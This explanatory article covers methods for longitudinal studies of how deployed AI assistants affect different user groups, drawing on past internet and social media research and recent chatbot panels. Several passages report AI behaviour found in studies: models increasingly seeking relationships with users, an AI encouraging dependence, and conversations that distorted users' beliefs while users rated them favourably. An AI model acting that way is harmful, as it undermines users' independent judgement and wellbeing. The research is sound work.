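# Designing longitudinal studies of how deployed AI affects different groups of users

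## What a longitudinal study of a deployed AI has to measure

A longitudinal study measures the same thing at two or more points in time. Researchers use such studies to find out whether AI systems in everyday use, such as chatbots and coding assistants, keep serving people well over months or years. They also want to know whether this holds for all the groups that rely on the systems, including beginners and experts, older and younger users, and speakers of different languages. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of people who use the company's AI model, Claude, notes that researchers often asked such questions about smartphones, video games and social media only after those technologies were widespread.

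AI developers test their systems before release, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures the system's output on the day of the test. It is a poor guide to the second year of use, partly because the software changes and partly because of factors outside the software.

### Why a launch test goes out of date

*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) argues that a one-time evaluation is no longer enough, because people learn habits by trial and error and from each other, and use tools in ways nobody planned. Some effects also appear only over long use. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives the example of an AI that repeatedly encourages a user to depend on it. A test that scores isolated answers cannot detect this, because each answer may look harmless.

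The AI also changes during the study. Developers replace the model or alter its settings, and release records do not always show when. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent (an AI that carries out tasks) and found that its performance also changed at times when no release was recorded. The mix of reviewers who graded the agent changed too, which hid a real improvement until the analysts adjusted for it.

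The study also has to measure who is still using the assistant. Suppose that 50 users rate it 8 out of 10 and another 50 rate it 4, for an average of 6. If half of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to almost 6.7, even though no one's rating has changed.

An average can also stay the same while the groups within it change. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor offers a score of 89% on a coding benchmark and evidence that staff finish their assigned work 32% faster. That evidence could miss changes in the engineers' own skills. In an invented example, half the engineers are senior, half are junior, and both groups average 60 on a test of debugging without help. A year later the seniors average 66 and the juniors 54, so the company's average is still 60.

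Over six months in Anthropic's study, users' sense of their own capability fell by only 0.09 on a five-point scale, but by 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds, according to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the 0.27 drop was on a single question, about building new skills and knowledge, on which scores held roughly steady among people aged 35 to 54 and rose slightly among those over 55.

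### Behaviour, judgement and consequences

A study could measure three kinds of things, and researchers can easily collect evidence on one kind but draw conclusions about another.

One set of measures covers how the AI behaves towards a group of users, including how often it makes errors for them, how often it refuses their requests, and how good its answers are in their language or on their kind of task. Researchers can measure much of this without asking users, by giving the AI the same prompts every month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they tried to build a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. These scores don't measure whether users liked the change or benefited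 from it.

A study also has to measure how the group judges the AI, separating satisfaction, which is what people report just after using the system, from considered approval, which is what they think once they have had the time and information to reflect. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had adjusted some versions of the model to seek a relationship with the user and others to avoid one. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A study that stopped on the first day would have greatly overstated the advantage these versions had a month later.

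The remaining family of measures covers changes in the group members' wellbeing, skills and independence of judgement. In the same trial, each participant kept one version of the model throughout, so the AI's behaviour was steady. Over time its appeal faded, but people became sadder about ending the conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. There was no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. None of these measures could have substituted for the others.

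Users can also approve of exchanges that weaken their independent judgement. In January 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of real conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that users tended to rate these exchanges favourably. Users surely also dislike some exchanges that help them. For example, a tutor that withholds the answer may irritate a student but teach them more.

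The claim that an AI "stays aligned with a group" can mean that its behaviour towards the group keeps meeting a stated standard, that the group's considered approval lasts, or that its members continue to fare at least as well as they would have without the AI. Satisfaction in the moment is not enough to support the claim. Considered approval is probably closest to what most people mean by the phrase, but studies that measure it also need to measure skill and wellbeing, because people have difficulty noticing the slow loss of an ability they have stopped using. A study of error rates can support only the claim about behaviour, however long the study runs.

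### Four sources of evidence

A panel is a group of people whom researchers survey repeatedly, and each round of measurement is a wave. Because the same people answer each time, a panel can show who changed. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and got answers from 624 of them in September. Losing the other 1,568 is an example of attrition, the loss of participants between waves, which is a chronic problem with panels.

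In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask different people the same questions each time. The samples include newcomers, whom a panel recruited two years ago would miss, but researchers cannot distinguish a population in which nobody changed from one in which gains and losses cancelled out.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use different AIs or none. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence of an effect. These trials tend to be short. In one variant, the deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop using a technology for a time.

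Usage logs are records that a service or browser keeps of what people did with an AI. They capture behaviour on a large scale without relying on anyone's memory, but contain little about how people's lives are going. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic drew separate samples of conversations for several outside research groups. It timed one sample to span the release of a new model so that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could compare usage before and after. According to Anthropic's account of the programme, the groups saw only aggregated results, not raw conversations. Logs sampled this way work like a repeated cross-section, because nothing links a person's conversations in April to the same person's in May.

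### Naming the quantity

Before choosing among these designs, researchers have to define the estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including for whom, compared with what, and over what period. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on social science methods, asks researchers to state it in terms that make sense without any statistical model. "Does the assistant still work for older users?" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify what counts as working or which periods to compare.

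*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes this test. The researchers randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (coefficient −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people had gone back to using AI. The estimand is the effect of a fourteen-day break, compared with a one-day break, on loneliness among active ChatGPT users. Measuring the effect of taking up ChatGPT for the first time, or of using it for a year, would require a different study.

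The "compared with what" part causes the most trouble. Mondal and Bhardwaj define the usefulness of an AI to a person as

U = C(after) − C(before),

where C is the person's capability on some set of measures. They let "before" stand for either of two things: the person's level before they ever used the AI, or their unaided level at the same later date. Take a junior engineer who scores 50 on a test in January, before getting a coding assistant. In December the engineer scores 70 with the assistant and 45 without it. The assistant's help in the moment is worth 70 − 45 = 25 points. The lasting change in the engineer's own ability is 45 − 50 = −5. Both figures are correct, and a company that reports only the +25 has answered a different question from the one the engineer might ask.

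The −5 may understate the harm the assistant did. Junior engineers normally improve over a year, and if this one would have reached 55 without the assistant, the assistant's effect is −10. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe usefulness as a counterfactual change, meaning a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Subtracting the January score from the December score measures that change only if the engineer's score would otherwise have stayed the same. A comparison group without the assistant can provide the 55.

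A study also has to define its user population as of a particular date. The people who used the assistant in January, including those who gave up in March, are a different population from those using it in December, and the people who gave up may be the ones it served worst.

### Change within a person, differences between people

Within-person change, which is how one person's score moves over time, can run in the opposite direction to the differences between people. *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional and Time-series Data* (2016) repeats an example from Hamaker about typing. Someone forced to type faster will make more errors, but fast typists probably make fewer errors than slow ones because they are better at typing.

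The same thing can happen with AI use. Here are three invented people, each measured in two waves:

| Person | Weekly hours of AI use, wave 1 → wave 2 | Unaided test score, wave 1 → wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 → 4 | 50 → 48 |
| Ben | 6 → 8 | 60 → 58 |
| Chloe | 10 → 12 | 70 → 68 |

In either wave, a person who uses AI for four hours more than another scores ten points higher, or +2.5 points per hour. But between waves, each person added two hours and lost two points, or −1 point per hour. A single survey would have shown only the positive relationship. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) describes Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data differs from the trends within its subgroups, and illustrates it with several studies of online behaviour.

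Faisal reports that Claude users who used AI more deliberately scored higher on self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36. This correlation compares different people, so it does not show that a person who becomes more deliberate will get to know themselves better.

Within-person change doesn't prove cause either. Ana, Ben and Chloe all lost two points between the same two dates. The extra hours may have caused the drop, or something else may have affected all three during that time.

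### Age, period and cohort

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews a long argument in sociology over how to separate age, period and cohort effects. Age effects come with growing older. Period effects come from events at a particular date. Cohort effects come from younger generations with different characteristics replacing older ones, so a society can change a great deal without any individual in it changing.

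Suppose an outcome changes by α with each year of age, π with each calendar year, and γ with each later year of birth. In a single survey, a person who is one year older was also born one year earlier, so the slope across ages is α − γ. In Anthropic's study, 75% of 18- to 24-year-olds rated AI positively, against 89% of people aged 55 and over. This could be because people warm to AI as they age or because this younger generation will stay cooler towards it for life, and one survey can't separate the two explanations. In a panel of people born in the same year, everyone ages one year with each calendar year, so the slope over time is α + π, and the effects of age and calendar year can't be separated. The fall in young users' sense of capability between March and September could therefore be due to their stage of life or to that particular autumn.

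Following people of many ages for many years looks like the way out, and it isn't, because age always equals the current date minus the date of birth. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, shows why with simple numbers. Suppose that all three slopes equal 1:

outcome = 1 × age + 1 × period + 1 × cohort.

Replace age with period − cohort, and the cohort terms cancel:

outcome = 2 × period.

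Age, period and cohort slopes of 1 each produce exactly the same data as slopes of 0, 2 and 0, where the only effect is a calendar effect of twice the size. Slopes of 2, 0 and 2 also produce the same data. In general, an analyst can add any number to the age slope, subtract it from the period slope and add it to the cohort slope without changing the fit, however much data the study collects.

An assumption from outside the data can help. Anyone who knows one of the slopes can work out the other two. Weaker assumptions narrow the range. In Bell's example, if theory rules out negative slopes for both age and period, the age slope must lie between 0 and 2. Bell warns that techniques that seem to need no assumptions have hidden ones. The problem affects only straight-line trends. If satisfaction drops suddenly in one month among users of every age, the drop is visible in the data, whatever the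 long-run slopes are.

In studies of AI, the more troublesome version of this problem probably involves the date a person first used an assistant rather than their date of birth. Time since first use equals today's date minus the start date, so the linear effects of the three can't be separated without a further assumption, as sociologists found with age, period and birth cohort. If satisfaction rises with months of use, users may be getting better at using the AI, the AI may be improving, or early starters may differ from late ones. Unlike birth dates, however, start dates can be randomly assigned. Early and late starters are then alike on average, which makes it reasonable to set the start-date slope near zero and separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. This assumption could still fail if people who learned on an older version of the model kept the habits they formed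 with it.

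## What long studies of the internet, social media and video games taught

Like AI assistants today, the home internet of the 1990s changed while people were still learning to use it. The best-known study of it, HomeNet, found harm in its first two years and very little a year later. Later research on social media and video games added bigger panels, company usage logs and randomised experiments, and the estimated effects mostly shrank as the methods improved.

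### HomeNet

In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave 93 Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection. Software recorded each person's hours online, emails and website visits. Participants answered surveys about their social lives and mood before they started and again in May 1997. *Internet paradox* (Kraut, Patterson and colleagues, 1998) reported on 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with their families, their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The team called this a paradox because people mainly used the internet to communicate, and communication usually does people good.

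Critics objected to the measures and to the sample, which the team had recruited through high school journalism programmes and community organisations. The families in the sample already had unusually strong social ties, and in 1995 few of their friends and relatives were online.

Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001), in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, an early version of the 2002 article *Internet Paradox Revisited*, added a third survey from February 1998. They analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys, using models of roughly this form:

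later loneliness = a + b × internet use + c × earlier loneliness.

The coefficient b compares people who began a period equally lonely but differed in how much they went online. This addresses the simplest objection, that lonely people go online more. But the comparison is still between different people, so any other difference between heavy and light users can distort it.

| Outcome | With more internet use, first 12–18 months | With more internet use, over 2–3 years |
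|---|---|---|
| Local and distant social circles | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Communication with family | Fell | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |

The participants may have learned to use the internet better, or the internet may have become better for them. Between 1995 and 1998 the number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled, and instant messaging became widely available. Kiesler and colleagues accept that following one group of people cannot separate these explanations, because experience and calendar time increase together. They lean towards the change in the internet, because a second panel, begun in 1998, showed mostly good outcomes within its first year. That comparison is suggestive at best, since the original sample included more teenagers,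 minority households and computer novices.

The second panel consisted of 446 people in 216 households that had recently bought a computer or a television. The researchers surveyed them three times over a year, and 83% completed the last survey. They had planned a randomised trial, in which half the computer-buying households got free internet service and the other half got $225. Within six months, 84% of the households given money had bought internet access themselves, while 94% of the free-service group had access. Because access differed so little between the groups, the researchers gave up on the experiment and analysed the data as an ordinary panel.

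People in this panel who used the internet more saw both their local (coefficient 0.12) and distant (0.15) social circles grow. They spent more time with friends and family in person (0.09) and felt more positive emotion (0.14). They also became slightly less knowledgeable about Pittsburgh (−0.03), less keen to stay there (−0.13) and slightly more stressed (0.01). The team wasn't sure why stress kept rising, but guessed that people had more electronic messages to deal with (Carnegie Mellon News, *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful*, 2001).

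The averages hid differences by personality. Heavier internet use went with less loneliness and higher self-esteem among extraverts, but with more loneliness and lower self-esteem among introverts. One could expect the reverse, since the internet offers company to people who find it hard to get elsewhere. People who already had plenty of social support also gained more in family communication and computer skill. The differences by age were less clear. With heavier use, adults gained more face-to-face time than teenagers did, while teenagers may have gained more social support.

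A related project, HomeNetToo, gave free computers and internet service to 117 adults, two-thirds of them African American, in a low-income community in the American Midwest and logged their use for 16 months. *The Impact of Internet Use on the Other Side of the Digital Divide* reports no effect on any of the project's measures of wellbeing or social involvement. The participants were online for an average of 43 minutes a day but sent only about three emails a week, probably because few of the people they knew had email. A sample of 117 is too small to rule out modest effects, since a simple test would detect a correlation of 0.1 only about one time in five.

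### Teenagers and social media

By the 2010s the debate had moved to teenagers and social media, and most of the evidence came from one-time surveys in which heavier users were less happy. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. It estimated that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06.

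Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, tracked changes within the same adolescents instead of only comparing different ones. They used a British household panel that had surveyed 12,672 people aged 10 to 15 over eight annual waves. Their random-intercept cross-lagged model separates lasting differences between people from each person's changes from their own average. A teenager who used social media more than usual in one year was, at most, very slightly less satisfied with life the next. The links between use and satisfaction ran in both directions, appeared mainly among girls, and varied with the method of analysis.

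Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied to the first of these papers in *Underestimating digital media harm*. They argued that it diluted a stronger link between social media and girls' unhappiness by pooling social media with television and other screen use, and girls with boys. They also objected to judging a link's importance by the share of variation it explains. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and that 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users have twice the risk, yet heavy use explains only about 0.9% of the variation in depression. This is a good reason to report risks for particular groups alongside correlations, though it doesn't show that heavy use causes the extra depression.

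In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022) tested whether averaging over all of adolescence hides effects at particular ages. They followed 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15, and again at about 19 for both sexes. They found no such pattern at other ages. Falls in life satisfaction also predicted later increases in use, regardless of age. Looking for effects at many ages raises the odds of finding one by chance, so the exact age ranges need confirming in another panel. But a study that recruited only 16- to 18-year-olds would have missed these effects.

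Studies that follow individuals cannot test some of the critics' claims. Haidt has argued that social media harms teenagers as a group, because once a whole class socialises online, a pupil who stays off also loses company. If so, comparing heavier users with lighter ones understates the harm, because both have lost something. Researchers would need to compare whole schools or towns instead. The panels also collected data only once a year, so they would miss an effect that came and went within a month.

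### Reported use and logged use

These panels relied on teenagers' own reports of their use, typically of hours on a normal school day. People answer such questions inaccurately. HomeNet's second panel included logs for some households, and self-reported use correlated with the number of logged sessions at 0.55 after six months and 0.42 after a year. The two measures covered slightly different things, which explains part of the mismatch. But *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of only 0.38 across many such comparisons.

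If people's mistakes have nothing to do with their wellbeing, they make any real link look weaker:

correlation with reported use = correlation with logged use × correlation between reported and logged use.

If the true correlation were −0.20 and reports were as accurate as HomeNet's at one year, a survey would show a correlation of about −0.08 (−0.20 × 0.42). So some of the tiny effects in the panels could be larger effects that poor measurement has shrunk. But if unhappy people overestimate their hours, a survey will link use to unhappiness even where there is no link.

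In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) used accurate play records instead of players' own estimates of their playing time. Seven game publishers supplied records for 38,935 players, whom the researchers surveyed three times over six weeks. They found little or no effect of playing time on wellbeing, in either direction, and estimated that an average player would have to play about ten more hours a day than usual to notice a difference. The reasons for playing seemed to matter more. People who played because they wanted to fared better than those who felt they had to.

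This is strong evidence that poor measurement was not masking a large average effect, at least for these games over six weeks. It is weaker evidence about harm that builds up over years. Each publisher's records also covered only its own game, so a player who switched to a competitor's game would appear to be playing less.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Even accurate logs don't show why some people use a service more than others. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) addressed this problem with a deactivation experiment before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers recruited 2,743 Facebook users through advertisements and asked each for the lowest payment they would accept to leave Facebook for four weeks. About 61% named a sum below $102. The researchers randomly offered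 some of these people $102 to deactivate and used the rest as a control group, then checked public profile pages to see who had complied. More than 90% of the group offered payment did, and fewer than 2% of the sample failed to complete the final survey.

Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. It raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, with the clearest improvements in life satisfaction (0.12) and anxiety (0.10). It also reduced people's knowledge of the news by 0.19 standard deviations and their political polarisation by 0.16.

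The experiment also allowed a direct test of the older method, which compares heavy and light users in a single survey. The researchers made that comparison in the same sample before anyone deactivated Facebook. Scaled to the same amount of use, it implied an effect of about 0.23 standard deviations, well over twice the experimental estimate. The gap may arise because lonely or depressed people spend more time on Facebook, or because something else, such as low income, leads to both.

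A month after the experiment, people who had deactivated Facebook reported using the app 23% less than the control group. Among iPhone users, who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the difference was only 8% and not statistically significant. The treatment may have changed how people estimated their use more than how much they used the app. This kind of error is a particular problem in a longitudinal study because it looks just like a lasting change in behaviour.

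*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025; published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026) repeated the idea on a much larger scale before the 2020 presidential election. The team included researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay away for one. Because both groups deactivated, they were less likely to drop out at different rates or to guess what answers the researchers wanted. However, the design measures the effect of five extra weeks away, rather than six weeks away compared with normal use.

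The outcome was an index built from three questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| After adjusting for the many outcomes tested | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| Reduction in daily use of the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
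| Reduction in total app use | 9 minutes | no clear change |

These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms, they amount to about 4 in every 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result also missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

The last two rows of the table show that participants who gave up Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and those who gave up Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The result therefore mostly measures the effect of swapping one app for others, and provides little evidence about the effect of spending less time on a phone. In 2018, when the researchers relied on self-reported time use, much more of the freed time seemed to go to offline activities.

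Here too, estimates differed between groups in ways the average didn't show. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and not distinguishable from zero. Leaving Facebook instead produced larger gains among people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the four Instagram groups really differed was borderline (p = 0.062). All participants were at least 18, so the experiments can't test the British panel's suggestion that ages 11 to 15 are sensitive.

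Allcott and colleagues also reran their analysis as if they had not run an experiment, once by comparing different people and once by following changes within the same people. Both methods gave estimates that erred in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. This casts doubt on the whole panel literature, because a bad month can change both mood and phone use. The small within-person effects in the teenage panels are probably still better than the cross-sectional ones they replaced, but researchers can't assume that they are accurate estimates of cause.

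The experiments have their own weakness, because the people who take part may differ from other users. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users, and only about 0.2% of them ended up in the main sample. People who will give up Facebook for $25 a week may well be those who get the least out of it. The researchers reweighted the sample to resemble ordinary users on characteristics such as education and politics, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

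### What carries over to AI

Studies of AI should expect small average effects, which require large samples. For a trial with two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level requires roughly

15.7 / d² people per group.

Detecting an effect the size of the Facebook one, 0.06 standard deviations, takes about 4,400 people in each arm of a trial. Surveying people before the trial as well as after can reduce that number considerably. But to detect the same effect among users over 65, for example, a study would need that many people over 65 in each arm. A trial of a few hundred people that finds no difference between groups of users usually provides very little evidence about whether the groups differ.

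HomeNet also shows how quickly a sound result can become outdated. When *Internet paradox* appeared in September 1998, its participants had already completed the survey that later showed most of the harm had disappeared. An AI study on that timetable would outlast several model versions. Recruiting new users at regular intervals helps, because researchers can compare people who have the same amount of experience but started in different years and used different versions of the technology. They can then at least see whether newcomers still respond as the first participants did.

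Early harm from AI may not fade, though, as the harm in HomeNet did. If Kiesler and colleagues are right, the internet improved for their participants largely because their friends and relatives joined it. An assistant, by contrast, is useful even to someone who knows no other users. Wider adoption could make matters worse if it leads people to ask each other for help less often. Zhao and colleagues suggest this kind of displacement as one reason people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely.

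Hours of use are also a cruder measure for AI than for games or Facebook. One student may spend an hour having an assistant write an essay while another spends it being quizzed on the same material, and both would look the same in a log of minutes. Researchers could distinguish them using conversation records, but collecting those would intrude much more on privacy. Most social media researchers also ask people about their mood, which would not reveal whether they had become less able to do a task without AI.

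It is also harder to tell who has stopped using AI than who has stopped using Facebook. Researchers could check whether a Facebook account was active by loading a web page, but AI is now built into search engines, word processors and phones, often without the user choosing it. People in the control group of an AI trial may be exposed to AI just by running a web search, whereas those in HomeNet's control group had to buy internet access to get online.

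## Surveys that follow the same AI users

Several teams have now surveyed the same AI users repeatedly over six months to a year. Most wanted to know how talking to chatbots affects loneliness or wellbeing. Like HomeNet's researchers, they face the difficulty that lonely people may be the ones who turn to the technology. The HomeNet equation covered only the direction from internet use to later loneliness, while a cross-lagged panel model also covers the direction from loneliness to later use.

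### The cross-lagged panel model

Suppose that the members of a panel report their chatbot use and their loneliness at every wave, and that researchers express each score as a distance from that wave's average. The model then consists of two equations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last wave + b × use last wave + error

use now = c × use last wave + d × loneliness last wave + error

The coefficients a and c measure how much people keep their position relative to others from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged coefficients, b and d, measure how each variable predicts the other at the next wave. If b is positive, people who used chatbots more at one wave tended to be lonelier at the next than people who had been equally lonely but used them less. If d is positive, lonelier people tended to use chatbots more at the next wave than less lonely people who had used them equally.

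Chatbot use can predict later loneliness without affecting it, so b may not measure an effect even though the use came first. *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, a study of loneliness and conspiracy beliefs, explains that the model assumes everyone fluctuates around the same average. But some people are lonelier than others year after year. A single survey score measures that lasting loneliness imperfectly, and a person's chatbot use can provide further information about it, which helps predict their later scores.

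An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that chatbot use and loneliness don't affect each other at all. Two-thirds of the variation in each comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest is random noise at each wave. The lasting parts correlate at 0.5, perhaps because people who live alone tend to be higher on both. Each variable then correlates with itself across waves at 2/3, and use correlates with loneliness at 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3, both within a wave and across waves. With standardised scores, the regression gives

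b = (1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3) ÷ (1 − (1/3)²) = 0.125.

The first 1/3 is the correlation between earlier use and later loneliness, and the subtraction removes only the part that the earlier loneliness score can account for. By symmetry, d is also 0.125. In a large panel both would be statistically significant, and a researcher might report that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other when they do not. *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, a study of adolescents, found that lasting differences accounted for between 64.5% and 70.9% of the variation, so the assumption of two-thirds is not extreme.

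### Removing the lasting differences

The random-intercept version of the model, which Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski used for British teenagers, splits every score into parts. In roughly the notation of *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation*, person i's score at wave t is

x(i,t) = μ(t) + B(i) + W(i,t),

where μ(t) is everyone's average at that wave, B(i) is the person's lasting distance from the average (the "random intercept"), and W(i,t) is whatever remains. Suppose that the average loneliness score at wave 2 is 4.0, and that Dana is usually 1.5 points above average. If Dana scores 5.0, then W is −0.5. Dana is lonelier than most people but less lonely than usual.

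The two cross-lagged equations then apply only to the W parts. The coefficient b now indicates whether people who used chatbots more than they usually did later became lonelier than they usually were. According to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*, this adjusts for all stable differences between people, including unmeasured ones, as long as their influence stays constant. The adjustment can shrink the estimates considerably. In *Dynamic development of psychological resources among parents and primary caregivers*, a Chinese study, the cross-lagged coefficients fell from 0.14–0.18 to 0.07–0.11, and two of the four were no longer significant at the 5% level.

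The random-intercept model needs at least three waves. Two variables measured at two waves give four scores per person, which yield 10 variances and covariances, too few to estimate the model's 13 unknowns. A third wave gives 21 variances and covariances for 20 unknowns, which is just enough. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes, citing earlier work on the method, that three waves can still give unstable results in small samples.

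Even with many waves, b measures an effect only if nothing else that changes over time affects both variables. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* makes this objection to random-intercept models in general. For example, losing a job in March may cause a person to use a chatbot more in April and feel lonelier in August. The random intercept does not adjust for this, because a job loss is not a stable trait.

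The adjustment can also remove too much. If someone took up an AI companion a year before the first wave and has been lonelier ever since, the model counts the extra loneliness as part of B, the person's lasting level, and removes it. The model then estimates only the effect of temporary ups and downs in use, which may be quite different from the effect of being a heavy user for years.

The gap between waves matters too. Suppose that people keep 0.7 of any deviation in use or loneliness from one month to the next, and that a one-point deviation in use adds 0.1 points to loneliness a month later. Over k months, the cross-lagged coefficient is

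k × 0.1 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹,

which comes to 0.10 after one month, 0.14 after four months and 0.02 after twelve. Surveys four months apart could detect this effect, and annual surveys would almost certainly miss it.

Researchers often assume that the coefficients are the same between every pair of waves, which makes the estimates more precise. They can check this assumption by comparing how well the model fits with and without it. In *Within-person reciprocal processes between AI feedback literacy and agentic engagement*, a three-wave study, the restriction did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.39). The check is especially useful when a chatbot's developer has replaced its underlying model between waves, because the old and new versions may affect users differently.

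### Loneliness and social chatbot use

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults over twelve months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one of the four surveys, and 979 completed all of them. In each survey, people reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as seeking advice on life decisions, having regular conversations or looking for companionship. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over that period, and the researchers took a broader measure of social connection.

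The two measures gave different answers about direction:

| Measure of loneliness | More chatbot use predicted more loneliness later | More loneliness predicted more chatbot use later |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes, in Hedrih's account |
| Broader measure of social connection | No significant link | Yes |

Folk and Dunn's abstract mentions only one direction of the link for each measure. On the single question, chatbot use was linked to later loneliness, and on the broader measure, low connection was linked to later chatbot use. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

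Measurement error could produce the result in the first column even if chatbots do no harm. A lagged model is supposed to compare people who were equally lonely at the earlier wave, but a single question measures loneliness imprecisely. Among people who gave the same answer, those who used chatbots more may already have been lonelier, and a later survey would then seem to show that they had become lonelier.

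However, the study could have missed a real effect on the broader measure. Folk and Dunn describe this measure as more stable, so there was less change in it for chatbot use to predict. There was also less relevant data than the total sample size suggests, since only 26% to 30% of participants reported any social use of chatbots at a given wave. A statistically significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on the other do not show that the two effects differ in size.

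The path from loneliness to chatbot use has stronger support because it appeared with every measure the researchers used. Chatbot use may still be harmful, but this panel's evidence of harm depends on a single survey question.

Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, which partly addresses the problem of causes that change over time. Hedrih reports that people who went through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but did not tend to use social chatbots more. Breakups therefore probably don't explain the link between social connection and chatbot use. An illness or a quarrel with a friend still could, if the survey did not ask about it.

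### Engagement and wellbeing at the same wave

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters, from fictional heroes to romantic partners. They surveyed 1,182 American users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year after their first survey. All had used the platform for more than a month before joining the study, and nearly half for more than a year, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when someone first starts using it.

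The researchers measured engagement in three ways: how much chatbots had become part of daily life (which they called intensity), how much people used them for companionship, and how much personal information people felt able to share with them. They measured wellbeing by averaging answers to six questions about topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely at the first survey used them 0.43 standard deviations more intensely a year later. They also went on to use chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and to feel more open with them (0.28). Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some who had come for other reasons had evidently begun to treat the chatbot as company.

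To connect engagement with wellbeing, Zhang and colleagues fitted equations of this form, with the subscripts marking the wave:

engagement₂ = f × engagement₁ + controls

wellbeing₂ = g × wellbeing₁ + h × engagement₂ + j × engagement₁ + controls

In the "indirect" link, f × h, early engagement is associated with later engagement, which is associated with lower wellbeing. This link was −0.03 for intensity (p = 0.025) and −0.02 for openness. The direct link, j, was also −0.03 for intensity but was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.51). The researchers conclude that sustained engagement predicts lower wellbeing.

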